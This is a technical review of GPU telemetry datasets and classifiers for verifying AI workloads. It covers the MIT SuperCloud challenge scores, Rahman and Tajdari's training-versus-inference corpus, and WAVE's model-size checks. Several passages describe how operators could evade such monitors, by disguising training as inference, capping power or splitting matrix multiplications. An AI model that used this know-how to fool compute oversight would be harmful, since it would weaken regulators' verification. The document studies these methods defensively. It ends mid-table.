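Despite these gaps, the MIT data were unusually detailed when they came out. Samsi and colleagues compared them with four earlier public traces (records of a cluster's jobs), two of which contain regular GPU readings. Microsoft's Philly trace covers 117,325 jobs from clusters where the company trained neural networks, and the Blue Waters trace covers 10.5 million jobs from a scientific supercomputer. Both have one reading per minute, and at that rate a window from the MIT challenge would contain one reading instead of 540.

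Newer traces are often larger but rarely more detailed. OpenEI, an energy data site, publishes about 13.8 million job records from the Eagle supercomputer, and NLR, a US energy laboratory, publishes about 11 million from Eagle's successor, Kestrel. The Eagle records include each job's GPU power. In the Kestrel records, NLR has replaced even the job type with a code. The *alibaba lingjun dataset 2023*, a trace from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, covers two weeks of neural network training on more than 800 servers.

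| Trace | Period | Usage data | Does it name the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT SuperCloud | 2021 | GPU every 0.1 s, CPU every 10 s | Yes, for 3,430 jobs |
| Philly | 2.5 months | GPU and CPU every 60 s | No labels listed |
| Blue Waters | 80 months | GPU and CPU every 60 s | No labels listed |
| Google | One month in 2019 | CPU summaries every 5 min | No labels listed |
| Atlas | 3 to 60 months | None | No labels listed |
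| Eagle | Several years | One record per job, with GPU power | No, job names are coded |
| Kestrel | Several years | One record per job | No, job names and types are coded |
| Alibaba Lingjun | Two weeks in 2023 | Job records | No, the type is a framework such as PyTorch |

The Alibaba trace is closest to what a verifier would want to observe, because it comes from a commercial cluster that trains neural networks. But PyTorch is a general library for building and running neural networks, so knowing that a job used PyTorch isn't enough to tell which network it trained.

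## Accuracies reported on the MIT benchmark

The best accuracy that Tang and colleagues published with the challenge sets is 93.02 percent. Using the middle minute of each series, a random forest correctly classified about 3,306 of 3,554 test windows among 26 networks. Always guessing Inception4, the largest class, would be right about 7 percent of the time, judging by job counts. The readings clearly contain a lot of information about which network a job is training. The forest's accuracy on a new job is much less certain, because most of the test windows may have had near-copies in the training data.

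### The baseline scores

Random forests and similar classifiers work best with a short list of numbers, so Tang and colleagues first compressed each window's 3,780 values (540 readings from each of seven sensors). They used principal component analysis (PCA) to replace the values with between 28 and 512 weighted sums that keep as much of the variation between windows as possible. Alternatively, they computed 28 numbers, called covariance features, from the products of the sensors' readings.

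The team trained three kinds of classifier on these numbers. A support vector machine fits boundaries to separate the classes by the widest possible margin. The other two, random forests and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, but XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting errors left by earlier ones.

The team also trained recurrent neural networks, which need no compression. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a window one reading at a time and keeps a memory of earlier readings. The MIT version processes the window forward and backward. The CNN-LSTMs first apply small filters that detect short patterns and shorten the sequence, which made training almost eight times faster.

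The table gives test accuracy in percent. The team ran the support vector machines and random forests on all five sets of random minutes, and ran each of the other classifiers on either the first set or none of them.

| Classifier | Input | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute, set 1 | Random minute, sets 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | PCA | 82.13 | 80.84 | 76.62 | 75.29 to 76.78 |
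| Support vector machine | Covariance | 67.24 | 73.21 | 71.66 | 70.55 to 71.32 |
| Random forest | PCA | 83.17 | 89.76 | 85.58 | 86.31 to 86.69 |
| Random forest | Covariance | 81.80 | 93.02 | 90.05 | 90.01 to 90.90 |
| XGBoost | Covariance | – | – | 88.47 | – |
| LSTM, 128 units | All readings | 82.57 | 92.09 | 90.81 | – |
| LSTM, 128 units, two layers | All readings | 80.51 | 91.90 | 90.52 | – |
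| CNN-LSTM, 128 units | All readings | 82.65 | 89.90 | 90.55 | – |
| CNN-LSTM, 256 units | All readings | 67.60 | 89.36 | 88.61 | – |
| CNN-LSTM, 512 units | All readings | 64.45 | 65.67 | 73.80 | – |
| CNN-LSTM, 512 units, small filters | All readings | 66.26 | 71.47 | 75.21 | – |

The best forest is 11 percentage points less accurate on the first minute of a job, which is often spent loading data, than on the middle minute. Its accuracy on random minutes is between 90 and 91 percent in all five sets, so that result depends little on which minutes were drawn.

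Bigger neural networks did worse. Going from 128 to 512 units cost the CNN-LSTM 24 points on the middle minute. Tang and colleagues suspect that their recurrent networks memorized the training windows, of which there are only about 14,000. XGBoost also overfitted, with almost no errors on its training data. (The team lists processor utilization among XGBoost's most useful inputs, although the challenge sets contain no processor readings, so its input may have differed from the forest's.)

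The covariance features raised the random forest's accuracy on the middle minute by three points but lowered the support vector machine's by more than seven. A likely reason is that some features are far larger than others, since the team standardized the readings before computing the features and doesn't mention standardizing the features afterward. This wouldn't affect the trees in a random forest, which compare one feature at a time with a threshold. A support vector machine usually works with distances between windows, and a few large features can dominate those distances.

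The forest's lead of 0.93 points over the best LSTM is small given the size of the test set. With about 3,550 test windows, chance alone could move a score near 93 percent by 0.8 points in either direction, and by more if errors tend to cluster in the same jobs.

Neither of them reaches the 95 percent accuracy that MIT asked for when it announced the challenge. The forest would need to make 28 percent fewer errors to reach it. It isn't clear whether "type of job" in the announcement means one of the 26 classes or one of the ten families. If half of the forest's errors were confusions within a family, such as between two sizes of U-Net, its accuracy by family would already be 96.5 percent.

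### How 3,780 readings become 28 numbers

The covariance features are worth working through, since they produced the best score and are simple enough to compute by hand.

1. Standardize the readings. For each sensor, subtract its average over the dataset and divide by its standard deviation. A value of 0 is then typical for that sensor, and a value of 1 is one standard deviation above average.
2. Write the window as a matrix M with 540 rows, one per reading, and 7 columns, one per sensor.
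3. Compute MᵀM, a matrix with 7 rows and 7 columns. To get the entry for two sensors, multiply their values at each moment and add up the 540 products. On the diagonal, each sensor is multiplied by itself.
4. Keep the diagonal and everything above it. The entry for power and temperature is the same as the one for temperature and power, so the lower half is redundant. That leaves 7 + 21 = 28 numbers.

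The result is not quite a covariance matrix, though Tang and colleagues call it one. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, so computing it requires first subtracting each sensor's average within the window. The standardization in step 1 subtracts an average over many windows, and the paper doesn't mention centering each window.

A toy example with two sensors and four readings shows the difference. The values are already standardized.

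| | Window A | Window B |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Power | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Sum of utilization × utilization | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of utilization × power | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of power × power | 4 | 4 |
| The same three sums after centering the window | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4 |

The GPU runs steadily at a high level in window A and swings around an ordinary level in window B. MᵀM gives the same three numbers for both windows, and only centering separates them. A GPU that stayed one standard deviation below average on both sensors would also get 4, 4 and 4, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

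For n readings of two sensors, the entry in MᵀM equals n × (covariance + product of their averages). The 4 comes entirely from the averages in window A and entirely from the covariance in window B. Real windows have seven sensors and will rarely match like this, but each of the 28 numbers still mixes how high the readings were with how much they varied.

Mixing each signal's level with its variance may well have improved the score. Used memory barely changes once training is under way, so its true variance is close to zero for almost any network, while its level depends on the size of the network and of each batch of examples. Centering would have removed that level. But the mixing makes the features hard to interpret, since what the paper calls the variance of power draw may mostly reflect how high the power was.

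The sums also don't depend on the order of the readings. Shuffling the 540 rows of every window would leave the forest's answers unchanged, so it cannot have used the rhythm of the training steps. The LSTMs received every reading in order and still did no better on the middle minute. They may have needed more data, but a classifier evidently doesn't need the order to reach 93 percent accuracy on this test.

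### Test windows with siblings in the training data

The roughly 18,000 windows in each challenge set come from at most 3,430 jobs. Tang and colleagues don't say whether they kept all series from one job together when they assigned 80 percent of the windows to training.

If they assigned series at random, the training data has an 80 percent chance of containing the other series from a two-GPU job when one is in the test set. For a test series from a job on k GPUs, the chance that the training data contains at least one other series from that job is 1 − 0.2^(k−1).

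| GPUs used by the job | Chance that a test series has a sibling in the training data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 4 | 99.2% |
| 6 | 99.97% |

The paper gives no breakdown of jobs by number of GPUs, but the share of test windows with a sibling in the training data must be high whatever the breakdown is. A job with k series produces, on average, k × 0.2^(k−1) series without a sibling in the training data. That is 1 for a single-GPU job, 0.4 for a two-GPU job and less for larger jobs. In the middle-minute set, at most 3,430 of the 17,767 windows, or 19 percent, can therefore be expected to lack a sibling, so at least 81 percent of test windows would have one. The share would be about 84 percent if 85 percent of the labeled jobs used a single GPU, as on the whole cluster, and above 99.8 percent if every job used five or six GPUs.

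GPUs working on the same job can produce nearly identical telemetry. When several GPUs train one network, each usually holds a copy of it, processes its own part of the batch and waits for the others after every step. Their memory use is then almost equal, and they pause at the same time. A random forest trained on data from one of these GPUs can label another by matching it to the same job, even if the forest has learned nothing that carries over to other jobs training the same network.

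An overall accuracy of 93 percent could hide a large drop on new jobs. Suppose 84 percent of test windows have siblings and the forest gets 96 percent of those right. It would then need only 77 percent accuracy on the rest to score 93 percent overall. If 99 percent of the windows had siblings, accuracy on new jobs would barely affect the overall score.

The scores alone don't show how much this happened. Siblings of equal length share the same middle minute, but their random minutes usually come from different parts of the run, so leakage should help more on the middle-minute set. The forest scores about 2.5 points higher there. But random minutes sometimes fall in the loading phase or at the end of a run, which would also lower the random-minute score. First minutes also line up between siblings, yet the forest scored lowest on them.

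The team's code should show how it split the data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's software list includes version 1.0 as *MIT Supercloud Data Center Challenge Workload Classification Challenge, v1.0*. Anyone could also rerun the test with a grouped split, using the job codes in the full recordings that Samsi and colleagues published.

Even then, a weaker form of the problem would remain. The team trained each network dozens or hundreds of times. If all the BERT jobs used one script with similar settings, a classifier could learn to recognize the script rather than the network. A stricter test would hold back every run with a certain dataset, batch size or code base, much as Ates and colleagues held back whole inputs on Volta.

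### The best epoch, and scores by class

A separate problem is that the recurrent networks were probably scored on the same windows used to pick their best epoch, or pass through the training data. The team trained each network for up to 1,000 epochs, stopping early if accuracy on held-out data hadn't improved for 100, and reported the accuracy at the best one. The paper's text calls the held-out data "validation" data, but its table reports the results as test accuracy, and each challenge set has only a training part and a test part.

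Accuracy varies a little between epochs, so the maximum of several hundred values is somewhat too high. The effect is probably small, perhaps a fraction of a point. Correcting for it would only widen the forest's lead on the middle minute, but might erase the best LSTM's 0.76-point lead over the forest on the first set of random minutes. The team chose the forest's number of trees by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a tenth of the data. This method is sounder, although siblings could leak between those tenths too.

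Tang and colleagues also give no scores by class. The four graph networks account for 131 of the 3,430 jobs, so a classifier that never recognized any of them would lose only 3.8 percentage points of accuracy if every job counted equally. The forest could have failed on all four and still reached 93 percent by getting 97 percent of the other windows right, but its macro-F1 would then be only about 0.8. The graph networks' actual share of the windows depends on how many GPUs each job used, so it could be higher or lower than 3.8 percent.

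The forest's errors could instead all be confusions among the nine U-Net variants, which make up 42 percent of the jobs. It would then label every other window correctly and mislabel about one U-Net window in six. An operator who wants to schedule jobs by type might be happy with that classifier but not with one that misses every graph network. The paper doesn't include a confusion matrix, which counts how often each class is mistaken for each other class and would show which case applies.

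### Results since the baselines

Weiss and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the baselines, soon reported 95 percent or more on the same jobs. Their idea was to use the whole run instead of one minute. They compared three ways to turn each series into the same number of values, N, per sensor:

- Take N consecutive readings from the start, the middle or a random point, as in the challenge sets.
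- Cut the whole series into N equal parts and compute either the mean or the standard deviation of each part.
- Apply a Fourier transform, which expresses the series as a sum of waves, and keep the N largest coefficients, which belong to the strongest waves.

They tried N = 100 and N = 1,000, then applied PCA and trained support vector machines, random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers. With consecutive readings, the best accuracy was 90 percent, from the middle of the series. With means or standard deviations of the whole run, it was at least 95 percent, and Fourier coefficients were nearly as accurate. N hardly affected the results except with readings from the start, which makes sense because 100 readings cover only the first 10 seconds.

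The study describes this as an improvement of 5 percentage points over previous work. That is the gain over its own 90 percent result, but the gain over the 93.02 percent of Tang and colleagues is only about 2 points. The 90 percent is close to the 89.76 percent that the earlier forest reached with PCA on the middle minute, so the 3-point gap between 90 and 93.02 percent probably comes from leaving out the covariance features. The study did not try those features on whole runs.

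| | Tang and colleagues | Weiss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 17,719 to 18,238 | 19,481 |
| What the classifier sees | 54 seconds | 10 or 100 seconds, or a summary of the whole run |
| Share used for training | 80% | 80% |
| How they assigned series | Not described | At random, with the same mix of classes in both parts |
| All series of a job on one side | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
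| Best accuracy from one stretch | 93.02% | 90% |
| Best accuracy from the whole run | Not tested | 95% or more |

The two studies used the same jobs, with nearly the same sensors and proportions, but they split the data differently and used different sets of series. A difference of 2 points between them could partly reflect which series were in each test set. Comparisons within the second study are more reliable because all its methods used the same series. A gain of 5 points on almost 3,900 test series is too large to be due to chance in the choice of windows.

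The accuracy may still be partly due to series from the same job appearing in both the training and test sets, because Weiss and colleagues split the data with a standard tool that balances the classes but doesn't group series by job. The GPUs of one job start, pause and stop together, so summaries of their whole runs could be even more alike than single minutes. The summaries may also reflect how long a job ran. With N = 100, each part covers 2.4 seconds of a four-minute job but six minutes of a ten-hour one, and readings vary more over six minutes. If some networks ran longer than others, a classifier could use that difference to help identify them.

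The classifier that uses the whole run meets MIT's 95 percent goal, but it can identify a job only after the job has finished. Its results can be used to study past use of a cluster or check an operator's records, but they come too late to move a job to better hardware or stop an unauthorized one. Weiss and colleagues name early classification as future work, and Tang and colleagues hoped that training on entire runs would help classify snapshots of jobs still in progress.

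Later scores on the labeled jobs are hard to find. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use the MIT recordings to forecast the power demand of data centers rather than to classify jobs. MIT's 2025 update, *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force*, mentions that dozens of undergraduates in short courses developed techniques for workload classification and other purposes, but it gives no accuracies.

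The same update does give scores for a contest on classifying satellite behavior, which used a stricter test. The winning team's F2 score, which is like F1 but gives recall more weight, was 0.95 on the public test set and 0.81 on a private one that contestants couldn't see. Part of the drop came from the data, since contestants had trained mainly on simulated trajectories and the private set contained mostly real ones. The Datacenter Challenge files include the correct labels for the test windows, so contestants can adjust a classifier until it does well on those windows.

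Rahman and Tajdari cite Tang and colleagues as evidence that telemetry can distinguish machine learning from other computing, but the MIT scores can't support that claim because the labeled jobs are all machine learning. A classifier with 93 percent accuracy on these jobs would still assign a weather simulation or a chatbot to one of the 26 networks, because those are its only possible outputs.

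## Purpose-built recordings: telling training from inference and other computing

A verifier who wants to know whether a GPU is training a model doesn't need to identify the model. If a classifier confuses a ResNet with a VGG, the result is still correct, because both count as "training". This makes the task easier than MIT's 26-class problem, but the "not training" class adds a difficulty because it has to cover everything else a GPU can do, from running chatbots and weather models to rendering films and sitting idle.

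Every labeled job in the MIT data trains a network, so a program that always output "training" would classify all of them correctly. The labels therefore can't be used to test whether a program can tell training from inference and other computing.

Rahman and Tajdari therefore made their own recordings and published them in June 2026. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Tajdari works at the University of Virginia. They want to support proposals such as an international agreement that would restrict large training runs and allow inference.

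### What they recorded

The recordings cover 1,404 runs and about 117 GPU-hours on nine models of NVIDIA GPU. The models range from a laptop card with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a data-center chip with 192 GB. Most of the GPUs were in rented cloud servers with up to eight GPUs each.

| Category | Work | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training, undisguised | Ordinary supervised training, such as ResNet on small images | 180 |
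| | Training with a full copy of the model on each GPU | 72 |
| | Training models of 7 to 70 billion weights, split across GPUs | 152 |
| | LoRA fine-tuning | 42 |
| Training, disguised | Training made to look like inference or other computing | 421 |
| Inference | Language models | 264 |
| | Image classification | 49 |
| | Speech recognition, image generation and similar | 39 |
| Other | Scientific computing | 65 |
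| | Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| | Rendering and video processing | 36 |
| | Idle GPU | 34 |
| | Miscellaneous | 14 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a few small matrices added to the model's original weights, which stay fixed.

Of these runs, 537 involve no training, which fills the largest gap in the MIT labels. The runs also include language models of the kind people use today, on much newer chips. But they are short, averaging less than three minutes each and totaling about 65 hours of clock time, so loading the model and data takes up a much larger share of these recordings than it would of a training run that lasts for weeks.

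Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that real data centers run a wider variety of work. They list inference for many users at once as one gap, and it is a serious one because companies run chatbots this way. They also don't include reinforcement learning in their list of ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates many answers, and an optimizer then adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. Such a job alternates between inference and training, so it would probably be harder to classify than anything in the table's first four rows.

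### From nine readings to 166 numbers

The raw material is nine NVML readings per second from each GPU. For each window, Rahman and Tajdari turn them into 166 features:

- 117 are simple statistics. For each of the nine signals, they compute thirteen numbers, including the mean, the standard deviation, the smallest and largest values, four percentiles and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.
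- 15 are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a signal resembles itself 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds later. They compute these for utilization, power and memory use.
- The remaining 34 describe more specific behavior, such as how fast memory use grows, whether power rises and falls in a regular rhythm, how much of the time the GPU is idle, and how much power it draws for a given utilization.

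Unlike MIT's covariance features, some of these depend on the order of the readings.

### One forest for AI, another for training

The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari propose for actual use makes its decision in two stages, each with its own random forest.

1. Is the work AI at all? This forest separates training and inference from everything else. It uses all 166 features.
2. If it is AI, is it training? This forest has learned only from examples of training and inference. It doesn't receive the features that describe absolute levels, such as the mean, the percentiles, the extremes and the range of power, memory use and clock speed.

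Levels help in the first stage because AI work tends to use a lot of memory and power, while an idle GPU uses little of either. The paper also mentions the activity of the tensor cores, the GPU's matrix-multiplication units, but none of the nine readings measures it. Levels can mislead in the second stage because both kinds of AI work can use a GPU heavily, and a job's power and memory use depend on the chip and the size of the model as well as on whether the job is training.

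Made-up power readings from three jobs show the problem.

| Job | Power, second by second (W) | Mean (W) | Coefficient of variation | Correlation with the reading 2 s later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a laptop GPU | 80, 60, 80, 60, 80, 60 | 70 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Training on a data-center GPU | 800, 600, 800, 600, 800, 600 | 700 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Chatbot on the same data-center GPU | 800, 800, 800, 600, 600, 600 | 700 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

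The chatbot and the data-center training job have similar mean power, while the laptop training job has a very different mean. The correlation in the last column is similar for the two training jobs and different for the chatbot. A random forest trained on the means might learn that 700 watts indicates training because its examples happened to include many training runs on large chips. Without the means, it has to rely on the shape and rhythm of the power signal.

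Leaving out the levels should also make the classifier harder to fool. An operator can lower a GPU's power draw to a level typical of inference, but this doesn't help against a forest that doesn't use levels. This protects only the second stage, because the forest that detects AI still uses levels and could miss training that imitates the power and memory use of a rendering job.

Two stages also help because a single three-way classifier can divide the probability of AI between training and inference. If it gave a window a 32 percent probability of training, 30 percent of inference and 38 percent of other work, it would label the window "other", even though the combined probability of AI is 62 percent. With two stages, the first forest would classify this window as AI, and the second would then compare only training with inference.

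Both forests must recognize a training window for the pair to catch it, so the pair can miss windows that one forest alone would catch. If each forest recognized 99 percent of training windows and their errors were unrelated, the pair would catch about 98 percent. Dropping the levels also discards some evidence, because training usually needs more memory than inference with the same model.

### The headline scores

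With 30-second windows from all nine GPU models, the random forest labels 98.21 percent of windows correctly, plus or minus 0.84 points. The detection rate is 98.90 percent and the false-positive rate is 3.06 percent. Rahman and Tajdari don't say whether these scores come from the two-stage version or from a single forest that decides directly between training and everything else.

The choice of a random forest made little difference. XGBoost classified 98.14 percent of windows correctly, and a support vector machine 96.19 percent. Logistic regression, which only compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, still got 89.81 percent right. Most windows are therefore fairly easy to classify, and the more flexible methods do better on the rest.

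Rahman and Tajdari's score of 98.21 percent must include disguised runs, although they present it as a baseline measured on undisguised work before they made the classifier more robust. The score is based on 1,396 runs, all but eight of those in the corpus, and only 983 runs were undisguised, so at least 413 of the runs scored were disguised. Their abstract also gives 98.2 percent as the accuracy "across the whole corpus".

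The rates also support this. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on training windows (98.90 percent) and on other windows (96.94 percent), weighted by the number of each. The reported 98.21 percent therefore implies that about 65 percent of the windows show training, which is closer to training's share of all runs (62 percent) than to its share of undisguised runs (45 percent). The reported precision of 97.39 percent doesn't fit as well, since it would require a training share of about 54 percent. Some of the rates may be averages over the five rounds of testing, or may count runs instead of windows.

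The 98.21 percent figure covers both disguised and undisguised jobs, so it isn't the accuracy on honest users' jobs. For undisguised jobs alone, Rahman and Tajdari report 100 percent accuracy on new runs when the classifier has already seen other runs from the same GPU models. The 98.21 percent figure also doesn't measure how well the classifier would detect new disguises, because it had normally trained on other runs with the same disguises it was tested on. In separate tests on unfamiliar disguises, it scored much lower on some of them.

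The mixture may also explain the false positives. All of the disguised runs are training, so the 3.06 percent comes entirely from undisguised inference and other computing. If a classifier that learns only from ordinary work makes no such mistakes, the disguised examples probably caused them, because a forest that learns from training disguised as inference will sometimes misclassify real inference as training.

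With a new window every 15 seconds, a monitor makes 5,760 decisions per GPU per day. At a false-alarm rate of roughly 3 percent per window, a GPU that runs only inference would produce about 176 false alarms a day. A verifier could wait for several flagged windows in a row before acting, which would remove most false alarms if the mistakes are scattered. Waiting wouldn't help if the mistakes are concentrated in a few kinds of inference, because those would be flagged in many consecutive windows.

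### New runs of known workloads

Rahman and Tajdari use a grouped split, so the classifier can't identify a test window by matching it to data from another GPU in the same run. Such matching may have happened with the MIT challenge sets.

The classifier may still have been trained on other runs of the same workload, meaning the same program with the same model and data. The paper's counts of distinct workloads range from 149 to 162, or about nine runs of each. If nine runs are assigned at random to five groups, the chance that all of them land in the same group, leaving none for training, is 1 in 5⁸, or about 1 in 390,000. The classifier has therefore almost always been trained on the workload it is tested on. The score of 98.21 percent measures how well it recognizes new runs of those workloads, much like the scores on Volta.

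Another test comes closer to what a verifier would face. Rahman and Tajdari removed one undisguised workload at a time, trained the classifier on the other undisguised workloads, and tested it on the one they had removed. The average accuracy was 97.6 percent, compared with the earlier 100 percent for undisguised work, so errors rose from none to about one window in 40. The earlier figure of 98.2 percent is a less fair comparison because it comes from a different set of runs.

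That is still a good result, but the average doesn't show how the errors are spread. The corpus has roughly 90 undisguised workloads, so an average error of 2.4 percent could mean that the classifier got two of them completely wrong, or that it made a few mistakes on each of many. The second case would be a minor problem. In the first, a company running one of those two workloads would face constant suspicion or could train models unnoticed, depending on the direction of the error.

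Removing a single workload is also a fairly mild test, because similar workloads often remain. The inference runs include Qwen-2.5 language models with 3 to 72 billion weights, so a classifier tested on one size may have learned from the others. A more informative test would remove all runs of a model family, or all language-model inference, and count how many of those windows the classifier mistakes for training.

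### What more detailed counters can tell

NVML reports the state of the whole chip. GPUs also have performance counters that record what individual kernels do, such as how many arithmetic operations they carry out and how many bytes they load from memory. Programmers read these with Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool for finding out why code runs slowly.

A system called WAVE uses these counts to check claims about language models. sept-usc's *Wave*, the code published with a 2026 conference paper, relies on the fact that a model's dimensions determine the sizes of its matrix multiplications, which in turn determine the counts. Given the counts, the software searches for a model that would produce them but violate the provider's claim.

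Suppose a cloud company promises its customers a model with at least 10 billion weights but runs one with 8 billion to save money. The software searches for a model below 10 billion weights that matches the counters. It should find one, which exposes the false claim. If the company had promised at least 6 billion, the search should find nothing, because no model below that size would match. The tests in sept-usc's *Wave* use claimed sizes 25 percent below and above the real one, for GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on three types of GPU.

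The software can also check a maximum model size, which is closer to a regulator's concerns. An operator might split large matrix multiplications into smaller ones so that the model looks smaller than it is. The published data for this test has 14 cases: one with no splitting, three with every layer split, and ten with one to five layers split at random.

Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE as earlier evidence that a classifier can tell training and inference from other computing. WAVE's published tests don't support that, because they all measure the size of a model during inference, not whether a job is training. WAVE's accuracy therefore can't be compared with Rahman and Tajdari's 98.21 percent. The two methods might work best together, with theirs used to identify what kind of work a GPU is doing and WAVE used to check the size of a model that an operator admits to running.

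Gathering this detail slows a job down because Nsight Compute often has to run a kernel several times to collect all the counters it needs. That is acceptable for a programmer studying a few seconds of work but not for monitoring a data center continuously. WAVE's code comes with a test of the slowdown. Rahman and Tajdari chose NVML largely because reading it doesn't noticeably slow the job down, so a verifier could leave it on all the time.

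### Asking for less than "training"

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* looks for signs that a GPU is doing real work at all, using measurements that don't depend on trusted counters or firmware. Knowing that a supposedly idle chip is busy is less informative than knowing that it is training, but it may be enough to justify an inspection.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that mainly records network traffic, and one of its goals is to tell inference from training. Operators would commit to records of their work in advance, and verifiers would check a random sample in a computing environment cut off from outside networks. This could provide stronger evidence than patterns in power readings, but it requires much more equipment and cooperation than polling NVML once a second.

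A third approach detects training without needing examples of it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU and fitted a model only to the operator's declared work, which was inference and idling. The model flags anything that doesn't match. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows with training, and as a continuous monitor it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The model can't distinguish training from other undeclared work, so an undeclared weather simulation would probably set off an alarm too.

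## Which signals identify a workload

Rahman and Tajdari's random forest receives 166 numbers, so its overall score doesn't show which readings its predictions depend on. This matters because an operator has to disclose each signal that a verifier asks for, and someone has to protect it from tampering. Some signals also depend on things that have little to do with the program, such as the cooling of the room.

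| Signal | What it measures | What moves it in a neural network | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Share of time with at least one kernel running | Waits for data, other GPUs or users' requests | Other programs on the GPU, a slow file system |
| Memory utilization | Share of time with memory being read or written | Fetching weights and intermediate results | Any program that moves a lot of data |
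| Memory used | Memory that programs have reserved | Size of the model and batch, optimizer averages, conversation cache | Software that reserves memory in advance |
| Power | Watts drawn by the board | Arithmetic and memory traffic | Power limits, clock speed, model of GPU |
| Temperature | Heat of the chip | Power over the recent past | Cooling, room air, the previous job |
| Clock speeds | Cycles per second of the processors and the memory | Heavy kernels that reach the power limit | Administrators' settings, overheating |
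| PCIe traffic | Data passing between the GPU and the rest of the server | Loading batches, saving copies of the model | Network traffic, other copying |

The MIT challenge sets lack clock speeds and PCIe traffic.

### Why a nearly empty GPU can read 100 percent

A GPU divides its work among many processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). An A100 has 108 of them, but GPU utilization can read 100 percent when a kernel occupies just one. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) demonstrated this by running an endless loop on different numbers of SMs. It then monitored 319 A100s at a university with NVIDIA's DCGM tool, which can report how many SMs are active. Half of the 7,399 jobs kept less than 5 percent of the SMs busy on average.

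Language models show the same problem. A chatbot first processes the user's prompt in parallel (prefill) and then writes its answer one token at a time (decode). *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) measured both phases on an H100 NVL. The main matrix multiplications reached 73 to 97 percent of the SMs' peak throughput during prefill, but only 6.5 to 12.7 percent during decode with up to eight requests at once. GPU utilization would probably be close to 100 percent in both phases, because some kernel is running almost all the time.

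More detailed counters can also be misleading. When one model decoded 32 requests at once, the throughput counter read about 72 percent for its matrix multiplications. But the H100 multiplies these matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and only 32 rows held real tokens, so half of that arithmetic was useless.

*Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) distinguishes five measures of GPU utilization, including the share of time any kernel is running (which NVML reports), the number of SMs a kernel needs and the share of memory bandwidth in use. A verifier who asks an operator for "GPU utilization" therefore has to name the exact counter. A classifier trained on one measure could fail on another.

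NVML's version is still useful for classification because it shows when the GPU goes idle and for how long, but it gives little information about how hard the GPU works between idle periods.

### What the other readings reveal

Memory use depends heavily on the size of the model. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) reports that software such as TensorRT, which runs trained models on NVIDIA chips, uses roughly as much memory as the model's weights occupy. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each needs 14 GB. Training it with Adam requires storing four numbers per weight (the weight, its gradient and two running averages). At four bytes per number, that takes 112 GB, plus memory for the intermediate results.

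Memory use alone doesn't reliably distinguish training from inference, because a verifier usually doesn't know which model is running. Training a 7-billion-weight model takes 112 GB, eight times as much as inference with the same model, but inference with a 56-billion-weight model also takes 112 GB. LoRA fine-tuning narrows the difference, since it needs gradients and running averages only for the small matrices it adds. Chatbot software may also fill most of a GPU's memory at startup by reserving space for its cache.

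Memory use also changes little once a job is under way. PyTorch keeps memory it has finished with instead of returning it to the GPU, which hides the rise and fall of intermediate results within a training step. Memory use is more informative at the start of a job. Rahman and Tajdari included the change in memory use over the first 30 seconds and the time until it levels off, but a monitor can measure these only if it is running when the job begins.

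Power reflects the program more closely. *Minos* shows that a Llama 3.1 model has different power patterns during prefill, when arithmetic limits its speed, and decode, when memory does. Power also depends on the clock speed. In the same study, capping the clock of an AMD MI300X at 1,300 MHz instead of 2,100 MHz reduced the power drawn by arithmetic-heavy programs but hardly changed the power drawn by a memory-bound physics code.

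Clock speed is ambiguous on its own because a low clock can accompany either very heavy or very light work. The GPU's power controller lowers the clock when a heavy kernel would exceed the power limit, but also when a light kernel doesn't need the speed. Administrators can also fix or cap it.

Temperature is roughly a delayed and smoothed version of power, plus the effect of the cooling system. It can reflect activity from before the window began, which helps a classifier if the same job was already running. In recordings as short as Rahman and Tajdari's, it can also mislead the classifier, because the readings may partly reflect whatever ran before the recorded job.

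PCIe traffic combines several kinds of data, so high traffic could mean that a job is loading training data or exchanging results with other servers. Sheinberg and colleagues examined a job on 16 GPUs in four servers, which they think was probably training a neural network. The data one GPU sent over PCIe matched the data its server sent over the network, because the GPU was passing it straight to the network card. GPUs in the same server often communicate over NVLink, a direct connection whose traffic doesn't appear in the PCIe readings.

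### Level and shape

Features computed from these signals describe either their level or their shape. Level features, such as the average or maximum, measure how much power or memory a job uses and give information about the size of the model and the batch. Shape features describe how the signal changes, including its rhythm, dips and autocorrelation. They can reveal the training step if the step is long enough for the readings to follow it.

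In the 16-GPU job, for example, the GPUs sat idle for about one second in every seven, presumably while they waited for each other, and this pattern repeated for 12 hours. Memory use stayed at 50 percent for hours, so it did not show the pattern.

Even a perfect rhythm can escape a badly chosen feature. Suppose a monitor reads this job once a second and gets six high values and one zero, over and over. In a long recording, the autocorrelations would be:

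| Delay (s) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
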